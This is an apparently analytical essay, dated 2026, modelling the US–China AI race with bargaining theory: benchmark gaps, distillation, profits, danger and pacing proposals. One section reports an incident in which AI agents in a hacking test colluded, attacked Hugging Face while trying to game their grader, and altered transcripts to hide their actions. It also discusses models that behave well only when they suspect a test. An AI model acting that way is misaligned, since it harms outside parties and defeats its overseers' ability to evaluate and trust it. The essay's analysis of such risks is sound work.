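In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before answering. It also published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anybody could download R1 and test it. Few people had heard of DeepSeek, and American technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). This is probably the event in the AI race that has looked most like a lost battle for the United States.

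One measure of the result is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP, gives approximate scores of 139 for R1 and 142 for the best American model. The gap between the two countries had been about 26 points in September 2023. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026) that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek and two to three months behind afterwards. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index found R1 had briefly matched the best American system in February 2025.

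These comparisons cover only models the public could use. In December 2024 OpenAI had announced results from an early version of a stronger model, o3, which it didn't release until the following April. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, scores the released version at 147 and finds that the best score has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, R1 was less than three months behind the best released model but about seven months behind o3. A Chinese official who looked only at released models would have thought the race much closer than it was.

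American observers could test R1 but couldn't see how DeepSeek had made it. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for V3, R1's base model, cost about $5.6 million. This figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many investors took it as a sign that catching up had become cheap. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

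An invented example shows how much that suspicion could matter. Suppose an American official thinks DeepSeek is equally likely to be a fast or a slow developer. A fast developer has a 60% chance of producing a model as good as R1. A slow one has a 10% chance if it works alone, but a 50% chance if it copies an American model. If the official is sure that copying was impossible, seeing R1 raises the probability that DeepSeek is fast from 50% to 86%. If the official is sure that a slow developer would have copied, the probability rises only to 55%.

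Both officials are reasoning correctly from the same event. DeepSeek knew how it had trained R1, and OpenAI could search its own records for suspicious accounts, so each had private information that affected how it should interpret the result. Fey and Ramsay give similar examples of rational rivals who disagree after seeing the same weapon in use.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. By November the gap on Epoch's index was back to about nine points. These results could mean that R1 had made China look stronger than it was, or only that American developers had since released better models.

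### How far behind Chinese models are

The latest broad comparisons date from October 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3% behind the best American one, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the underlying scores on the LiveBench benchmark as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for the leading Anthropic model. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), a Korean news article, reports that later that month the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, fourth in the world and three points behind the best American model.

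A 3% gap in test scores is hard to interpret, and it looks larger when measured by points missed. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model missed 14% more points than Anthropic's. Gaps between scores also tend to shrink as the best models approach full marks, even if one of them is still much better at harder work.

CAISI tries to avoid this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, from the pattern of which models solve which tasks. Its scale works roughly like this:

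odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model 400 points better than another has ten times the odds of solving the same task. If one model has a 50% chance, a model 200 points better has about a 76% chance. The lag in months is the time since an American model first reached the same ability.

Using this method, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing developer Z.ai released in June, matched an American model from the previous December, and that its hacking ability matched that of an American model from February. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

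| Source | Chinese model | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| SCSP | Kimi K3 | General | 5 points on Epoch's index, or about 4 months at the recent rate |

The estimate used so far, about six months, is near the middle of this range. It is also close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, although the lag has varied from four to 14 months.

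Two publications in November nevertheless gave conflicting pictures of the American lead over China. A joint investigation led by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. It cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. On that evidence, the lead in hacking was about five months, only slightly shorter than the assumed six. A week later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen China's lag to as much as nine months.

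### Hidden models, chosen tests and copied answers

All of these figures leave out models that developers keep to themselves. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that one of the main reasons was the model's skill at turning software flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI estimated that the model was around seven months ahead of the trend on this skill. If Anthropic had kept quiet, its rivals would have had little sign of this jump. Fudenberg and Koh showed that such secrecy also makes an agreement to slow down harder to sustain.

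The US government can test models from both countries, while China has no comparable access to American ones. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers. CAISI also tested Mythos Preview with some safeguards switched off, which it could hardly have done without Anthropic's help. But the US may lose some of its access to Chinese models, since Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced systems, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

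Developers can also choose which results to publicize. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between those of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test, which no developer could have trained on. The test asks a model to rewrite programs in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 scored 61% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. On a public test of high-school competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and the best American model scored 100%. GLM-5.2's score was therefore 48% below the best American score on the private test and 1% below it on the public test.

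Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced an even sharper disagreement in July 2026. It beat the leading public American models in a ranking of website coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that its release had reset the race overnight. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Both results could be right, because a model can be excellent at one kind of work and mediocre at another, which usually makes it harder to agree on who leads an AI race than on who holds a town in a war.

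Distillation makes even an accurate benchmark score harder to interpret. SCSP accepts that benchmark results alone can't separate what Chinese engineers achieved themselves from what they copied. It reports that, by Anthropic's own count, four Chinese firms used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 28 million of these to Alibaba and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

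Unlike a battle in Slantchev's model, a result that a developer achieved partly by copying a rival is a poor guide to its later results, because the rival might cut off access. A copier also tends to follow the leader, so it might stay only four months behind for years and still have little chance of reaching a decisive breakthrough first. An American government that believed this would offer China much less than the measured gap seems to justify.

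### What the prize is worth

Neither side has much private information about the value of advanced AI, because nobody has built the systems that would determine it. Both can see how useful today's models are. Caixin Global (2026), summarizing Stanford's AI Index, reports productivity gains of 14% to 50%, but also that robots succeed at only 12% of real-world tasks. Stanford put total investment in AI at $581.7 billion, which reflects what investors hope advanced AI will be worth, and they could all be wrong.

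The same news can also mean different things to each government. Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese technology, said in written testimony to Congress that China's policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. If he is right, they may care less about a breakthrough in an American laboratory than about which models businesses use. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, in the month before China Daily's report. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) likewise suggests that the American strategy of betting on the most advanced models could be losing ground to cheaper models. Each country could therefore believe it was ahead in the part of the race that mattered.

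A deal could become harder to reach if both sides learned that the prize was larger than they had thought. Suppose racing costs each side 10. If the prize is worth 100, the bargaining range covers 20% of the prize. If the prize is worth 1,000 and the costs stay the same, the range covers only 2%, so a small disagreement about who is ahead can eliminate it.

None of the evidence so far shows whether AI could give anyone a decisive advantage. Sales figures and test scores can make such an advantage seem more or less likely, but the only proof would be somebody gaining one, and by then it would be too late to bargain.

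### How dangerous the technology is

The most informative accident so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately, but some found a way to communicate, and many then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack was harder to keep quiet than a failure inside OpenAI's own network would have been, because the victim was another company.

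OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate an attack by AI agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and were trying to fool the program that would grade them. The agents realized that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, but they joined because they thought it would help the others cheat and were generally inclined to help one another.

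According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported publicly that the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, the outsiders, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the grading worked. The difference affects what other developers should learn, because agents that cooperate to deceive their evaluators are more worrying than agents that look up answers.

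The researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unedited transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where noted. They did not examine earlier incidents during training or a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

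The AI agents had also interfered with the evidence, disguising some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked. The alterations were small, and the agents seem to have been trying to fool the grading program, not people. But even a completely honest developer that relies on such transcripts could misjudge the danger.

The accident also revealed something about who was ahead. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, and rivals might not otherwise have known it existed.

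Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the clearest example of someone who changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said the incident and AI's growing ability to help build its successors were the two things that convinced him AI companies must slow down. He worried that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He acknowledged that others could dismiss the incident because nobody was hurt, the economic damage was small and only one company was responsible.

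Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk then supported pacing, but this is weaker evidence that the incident changed their views. Hassabis had already said in January that a slower pace might be good. Fudenberg and Koh note that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on the tools needed for pacing. Chinese developers have drawn some similar conclusions from their own models. In August Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at hacking (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A Beijing-based researcher told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay.

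Unless there is an accident, outsiders depend on what developers show them. Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of its own employees. One candidate is METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems and employs two of the three Hugging Face investigators. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access and called on governments to require other companies to do the same. A rival government without such access might still get a more reassuring picture than the evaluators do.

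Safety tests would also become less informative if models learned to recognize them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident planned around how they thought the program would grade them, and a model that suspects it is in a safety test might behave well only during the test.

Suppose a safe model passes a test 99% of the time, while an unsafe one passes 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If the unsafe model never suspects a test, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 2.5. If the unsafe model suspects a test 90% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by only about 1.1, so the developer learns very little.

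### Whether warnings come before the decisive event

In Slantchev's model, a side can't lose the war until it has lost all its objectives. If A and B each start with five of ten objectives and A wins 60% of battles, the war lasts at least five battles and about 19 on average, so the two sides can learn a good deal before either collapses. An AI race has no such minimum, because the first result that clearly shows who is ahead might also decide the race.

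Suppose that in each half-year there is a 20% chance of a decisive breakthrough and a 30% chance of a lesser result that shows which side is stronger, and that the two never happen together. The chance that at least one lesser result comes first is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%

On average, 1.5 such results will arrive before the race ends. If the rivals need three of them to agree on who is stronger, they have a 22% chance of getting that many. If both kinds of result came twice as often, both figures would stay the same, but the rivals would have half as long to negotiate after each result.

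The evidence so far mostly suggests that warning comes gradually. The best score on Epoch's index has risen steadily since September 2024, and the trend shows no sign of a single leap that would leave everyone else behind. Mythos Preview was a sudden jump in hacking ability, but according to evidence from the House Homeland Security Committee, a Chinese model matched it within five months. R1 was also a shock, but it wasn't decisive. If progress continues like this, rivals will see many more results before any one of them could be decisive.

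Accidents seem to follow the same pattern. According to The Decoder, METR had recorded dozens of less serious incidents across all the major AI companies before the Hugging Face attack became public. If harmful behavior usually appears first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, developers should get plenty of warning.

Amodei's argument suggests this may not last, because agents with the same faults could do far more damage once they are more capable. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the next serious incident will be a disaster. If that chance stays at 5%, the developers have an 81% chance of getting through four incidents without a disaster. If it doubles after each incident, they have only a 41% chance.

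A company could also make a sudden advance internally while a public index shows steady progress. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build new models. If so, the company that gained most from this might have a much better model before anyone else saw a result, and its rivals would learn about the lead only when it released the model or used it against them.

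## Whether racing costs the racers anything

In the war models, every battle leaves the two sides with less than they would have had in peace, and a settlement saves them that loss. AI development may not work this way, because a developer that keeps going can win customers and learn how to build better systems. Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost. In their model, both firms earn more when both advance equally, and only the danger of a disaster gives them a reason to slow down.

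### How profit changes the bargaining

The invented race between a leader and a fast rival can be extended to include profit and danger. As before, each side has a 10% chance per half-year of a breakthrough that wins a prize worth 1. Let n be each side's net profit per half-year, which was −0.01 in the original example. Let λ be the chance per half-year of a disaster that destroys the prize and ends the race with nothing for either side. If V is what the two sides together can expect from racing to the end, then

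V = 0.20 + 2n + (0.80 − λ)V

which gives

V = (0.20 + 2n) / (0.20 + λ)

Assume for now that a settlement delivers the whole prize at once and safely, so the two sides have 1 to divide. They then have a bargaining range whenever V is less than 1. This happens when λ is greater than 2n, meaning that the chance of losing the prize in a half-year exceeds the two sides' combined profit in that half-year, measured as a share of the prize.

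| Each side's profit per half-year (n) | V with no danger | V if λ is 2% | V if λ is 5% | V if λ is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| +0.01 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| +0.03 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 0.87 |

When racing costs each side 0.01 and there is no danger, a deal saves 0.10. If racing instead earns each side 0.01, each can expect 0.55 from the race, and no division of the prize gives both that much. A deal becomes possible again only if λ is above 0.02. Fearon's puzzle doesn't arise in the profitable, safe race, because no bargain would be better for both rivals, and they would be right to continue even if they knew everything about each other.

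Whether a deal exists depends only on the racers' combined profit. Suppose the leader earns 0.01 per half-year while its rival loses 0.03, and there is no danger. Racing is worth 0.55 to the leader and 0.35 to the rival, so both would accept a deal that gives the rival between 0.35 and 0.45. The rival's losses make a settlement possible, but they also weaken its bargaining position.

### A prize that nobody has built yet

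Two armies can divide disputed territory on the day they stop fighting, but two AI developers that stopped development would have only the income from today's models to divide, because advanced AI does not exist yet.

Suppose n is +0.01 and λ is 0.02, so that the race is worth exactly as much as an immediate prize. If both sides stop for good and never get the prize, the settlement is worth nothing to them, ignoring what they earn from existing products. Each side would then prefer to stop only if it thought a disaster would be more than 5.5 times as bad as winning the whole prize would be good.

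The two sides could also agree to build the system together. Suppose the chance of disaster while racing, λ, is 5% per half-year, which makes the race worth 0.88. A joint project that moves at half the speed, with a 10% chance of success per half-year, exposes both sides to danger for longer. If the project only breaks even, it beats racing only if it cuts the chance of disaster to below about 1.4% per half-year. If it keeps earning the same profits as the two racers did, a cut to 3.6% is enough.

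These figures assume that neither side minds waiting. If each side valued a gain 5% less for every half-year of delay, racing would be worth 0.77, and a half-speed, break-even project would be worth 0.69 even if it were perfectly safe. A slower settlement is therefore attractive only if it brings continuing income, or if it greatly reduces the danger and the two sides are patient enough to value that.

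However, a developer's profit can hide a cost of racing. Suppose each firm earns 0.04 per half-year from models it already sells and spends 0.03 on developing new ones, so that n is +0.01. If there is no danger, the race lasts five half-years on average. Racing would then be worth 1.10 to the two firms together, while a settlement that delivered the prize at once and let both keep selling their existing models for the same five half-years would be worth 1.40. Measuring the cost of racing requires comparing a firm's profit in the race with its profit under the deal, but its accounts show only its profit in the race. Its profit under the deal depends partly on whether customers would leave for a developer outside the agreement.

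### What the developers spent and earned in 2026

Anthropic came close to breaking even in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

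OpenAI lost far more. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion even though its revenue grew by about half (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of stock-based pay (金融界 2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*). With that included, OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion. It expected to burn $45 billion in cash over the year (Dina 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). But its adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09 in one quarter.

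The two firms together lost about $14 billion in the quarter, or $28 billion per half-year at the same rate. If they were racing for a prize of $10 trillion, an invented figure, they would be losing about 0.28% of it per half-year. A deal would save them 1.4% of the prize over a race of five half-years. In the extended example, a 0.28% chance of disaster per half-year would reduce the value of racing by almost exactly as much as these losses would. People who expect an enormous prize from AI should therefore worry more about even a small chance of disaster than about the losses.

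Part of the $14 billion would still be spent after a settlement, since it pays for running models that customers already use. Price competition also reduces profits. Nolan reports that Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. A settlement that ended this competition would benefit the firms at their customers' expense. Fudenberg and Koh mention a related criticism of pacing, that government intervention might mainly protect the firms already in the lead.

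A deal can't save money that a firm has already promised to spend. By November Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expected to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). That comes to more than $100 billion a year, while its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year. To the extent that Anthropic would owe this money even if it stopped racing, the commitments are not a cost of continuing, however large they are.

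Anthropic may also become better at developing AI as it continues. Rijo reports that the company told investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to speed up its own research, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An AI developer that succeeds in this plan would start each round stronger than the last, whereas the states in Filson and Werner's war model run down their resources as they fight.

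### The companies behind the developers

Large technology companies that build data centers do much of the spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The table combines planned spending from Fitzgerald with results from a Chinese news report on the companies' earnings (王 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying its running costs and capital investment.

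| | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Cloud revenue, third quarter | Cloud growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | No comparable business | No comparable business |

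A company with negative cash flow can still be profitable. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the quarter, and a data center can earn money for years after the company has paid for it. But AI chips become outdated quickly, so the buildings and equipment may be worth much less than they cost if demand is lower than expected. According to 王, the rating agency S&P expects six of the biggest spenders to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Some of the figures also reflect payments unrelated to racing, such as the $5.2 billion European Union fine Alphabet paid in the same quarter.

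These companies can keep racing as long as investors fund them. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day after it reported its results, and Meta's fell 7%. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, pointed out that Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities, but that the wider boom depends on continued funding from capital markets. If funding became scarce, the weaker firms might face the same pressure to merge as Sky and BSB did in 1990.

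### What the race costs governments

Private investors finance most of the race, so the American government pays for little of it directly, and it gets tax revenue and economic growth from the spending. China's state-owned banks play a larger part. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, which is less than the four American companies spent in the third quarter of 2026.

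Export controls are a clearer cost of rivalry between states. In early 2025 Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the US government restricted sales of its H20 chip to China, and it also lost later sales. Chinese developers have had to work with fewer advanced chips. But controls also reduce China's chance of reaching a breakthrough first, so they shift the bargaining range in America's favor as well as widening it. A US government that thinks the controls work may consider them worth Nvidia's losses.

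Continuing to race therefore probably costs the United States little money compared with what its government thinks is at stake, and may even bring a net financial gain. If so, the main benefit of a deal between the two governments would have to be a lower risk of an AI disaster or of a war over who controls the technology.

### Who pays and who is in danger

Shareholders and lenders bear most of the financial losses, and they agreed to take that risk. But a disaster could harm everyone, including people who own no part of any AI company, so racing can be worthwhile for the firms even when it is terrible for everyone else.

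Suppose each firm earns 0.01 per half-year and λ is 0.01. Racing is worth about 1.05 to the two firms together, so they prefer it to an immediate, safe settlement worth 1. The race has a 4.8% chance of ending in disaster. If outsiders would lose 50 times the value of the prize in a disaster, their expected loss from the race is 2.4 times its value. The firms would impose that expected loss to gain about 0.05 between them.

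Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster hurts firms only by ending their profits. They note that firms would find it easier to agree on pacing if they also cared about the losses to society. Real executives would have some reason to care, since a bad enough disaster would also harm them and their families.

Anthropic also has a legal duty to consider outsiders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will generally be able to choose a majority of the board. This arrangement may lead Anthropic to give more weight to danger, but under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Mowshowitz notes that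 Anthropic is not prepared to pace development alone, and he considers the trust good for governance but not focused on AI safety.

Governments answer to more of the people at risk than firms do, but neither the US nor the Chinese government answers to people in other countries. Those people would suffer in a global disaster but have no guaranteed share of the prize, so a settlement that suited both governments might still leave everyone else in too much danger.

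### Whether there is a race to settle

Some critics object that a race implies a finish line, whereas AI competition is mostly about selling products and using them well. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), arguing that countries rise by spreading broadly useful technologies throughout their economies, and that being first to invent them matters less. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century partly because it trained many ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to work.

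Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, sees a similar strategy in China, built on cheap, open-weight models that are easy to export. Because anyone can download these models, they are hard to make money from, so Chinese developers have to keep training costs low. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, thinks that China can pursue both the most advanced AI and wide deployment, and that deployment may matter more to the rest of Asia.

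Others reject the idea of a US–China race more completely. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, called it "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the strongest versions of this race narrative come almost entirely from the West. According to the quoted passage, the real race to artificial general intelligence is mainly between American companies, and many people who promote the Chinese threat profit from the investment and light regulation it helps justify. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also denies that a US–China race is under way, though it accepts that the rhetoric has moved in that direction. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares the American reaction to DeepSeek with the alarm over Sputnik and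 questions how real the race is.

The critics are right that many Chinese policies make more sense as a plan for adoption than as an attempt to gain a decisive advantage. But opinion in China varies. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’*, reports a China-based academic's warning that the country must not lose and that falling behind could affect its leverage over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea takes hold. American talk of winning could then help push China into racing.

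If there is no decisive prize, the chance of a breakthrough in the extended example falls to zero, and the joint value of competing is 2n/λ. With no danger, profitable competition can go on indefinitely, and the firms have no more of a contest to settle than car makers do. But if each firm's profit n is 0.01 and the danger λ is 0.02, competing is worth 1, while an agreement that halved both firms' profits and cut the danger to a quarter would be worth 2. So if the critics are right, the firms have much less reason to bargain over who wins, but they still have reason to bargain over safety.

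Different goals might make a deal between states easier. Suppose the United States puts 80% of its value on leading in the most advanced systems and 20% on worldwide adoption, while China does the reverse. If each got the goal it valued more, each would have 80% of what it wanted, compared with 50% if they split both goals equally. China would still need some assurance that the American systems wouldn't threaten it, so the two goals may be hard to separate.

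If the real race is between American companies, a deal among them would remove most of the pressure, as Amodei suggested at Davos. But a Chinese developer could still make a pause expensive, even if it weren't aiming for artificial general intelligence, by continuing to improve its models and selling them to the customers of the firms that had stopped.

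## Whether a racer can stop and be seen to have stopped

The war models assume that a side can stop fighting and that its opponent will notice. An AI developer can stop too, and would keep the systems it had built. But its rivals would struggle to tell whether it had stopped, and other developers could take its place.

### A ceasefire and a halt in development

| | Ceasefire | Halt in AI development |
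|---|---|---|
| What each side keeps | Its territory and army | Its models, chips, data and staff |
| What continues | Recruitment, training and supply | Sales of existing models, and perhaps small-scale research |
| How fast it can resume | Within hours or days | Almost at once, from a saved copy of a partly trained model |
| What outsiders can see | Shooting and troop movements | Withdrawn or delayed products, but not what a company's chips are doing |
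| Who can take a stopped side's place | Usually nobody | Any other developer with similar abilities |

Under the Korean armistice of 1953, both armies pulled back two kilometers from an agreed line that each could watch. They also promised not to bring in additional weapons, which neutral inspectors tried to check at the ports. The line has mostly held, but in 1957 the American-led command accused North Korea of secretly rearming and stopped complying with the limit on weapons. A halt in AI development resembles the promise about weapons, because it concerns what each side builds where the other can't see.

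Outsiders can more easily see when a developer stops selling a model than when it stops training one. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune 2026). Customers knew immediately, but they couldn't tell from the suspension whether Anthropic was still training its next model.

A developer that stops alone may also achieve little. In an essay published before Amodei's call for pacing, Anthropic acknowledged that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a better way to decide what should happen next. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes this passage and notes that no company paused after the 2023 open letter. None could be confident that the others would follow.

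### What a leader loses by stopping alone

According to Felstead, METR found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles about every four months. If a leader is six months ahead of its rival on this trend, its systems can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. The table shows how much of this advantage would remain if the leader stopped and the rival continued at the same rate.

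| Length of the leader's halt | Lead afterwards | Length of tasks, compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| 2 weeks | 5.5 months | 2.6 times |
| 6 weeks | 4.6 months | 2.2 times |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | None | The same |

If both stopped, the ratio would stay at 2.8 however long the halt lasted. A leader only six weeks ahead of another American firm would lose its entire lead in a six-week halt.

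The invented race between a leader and a fast rival gives the cost as a share of the prize. Racing to the end is worth 0.45 to each of them. If both stop for half a year, and neither minds waiting, each can still expect 0.45 afterwards. If only the leader stops, there is a 10% chance that the rival has a decisive breakthrough in the meantime, so the leader can expect

0.90 × 0.45 = 0.405

and the rival's prospects rise to 0.495. If both were so close to a breakthrough that the rival had a 30% chance in that half-year, the leader could expect only 0.315. A short halt therefore becomes more expensive near the end of a race, which is also when the systems are likely to be most dangerous.

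### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Amodei's September 2026 essay proposed three steps to deal with this problem. First, each leading company would embed outside evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the government supervisors some banks host. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI could advance without checks. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. A company can take the first step alone, but the other two require its rivals to act as well.

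Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive people or act on their own. Researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling more capable systems. With today's models, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

On November 30, his follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing.

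Anthropic also made a small start on the speed limit. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using that model for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that this wait could grow over time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had also delayed training its next model. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the training delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days instead of the current 14.

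In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver needs to stop, while Amodei is offering to slow down to 85.

Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models will come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. These figures may overstate the delay, because Anthropic can keep using its older models for research during each wait.

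Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day news of the delay first came out. Share prices can rise for many reasons, but this is some evidence that a leading company can slow down a little without investors punishing it. Investors might react differently to a delay of six months.

### What Anthropic and its rivals have done

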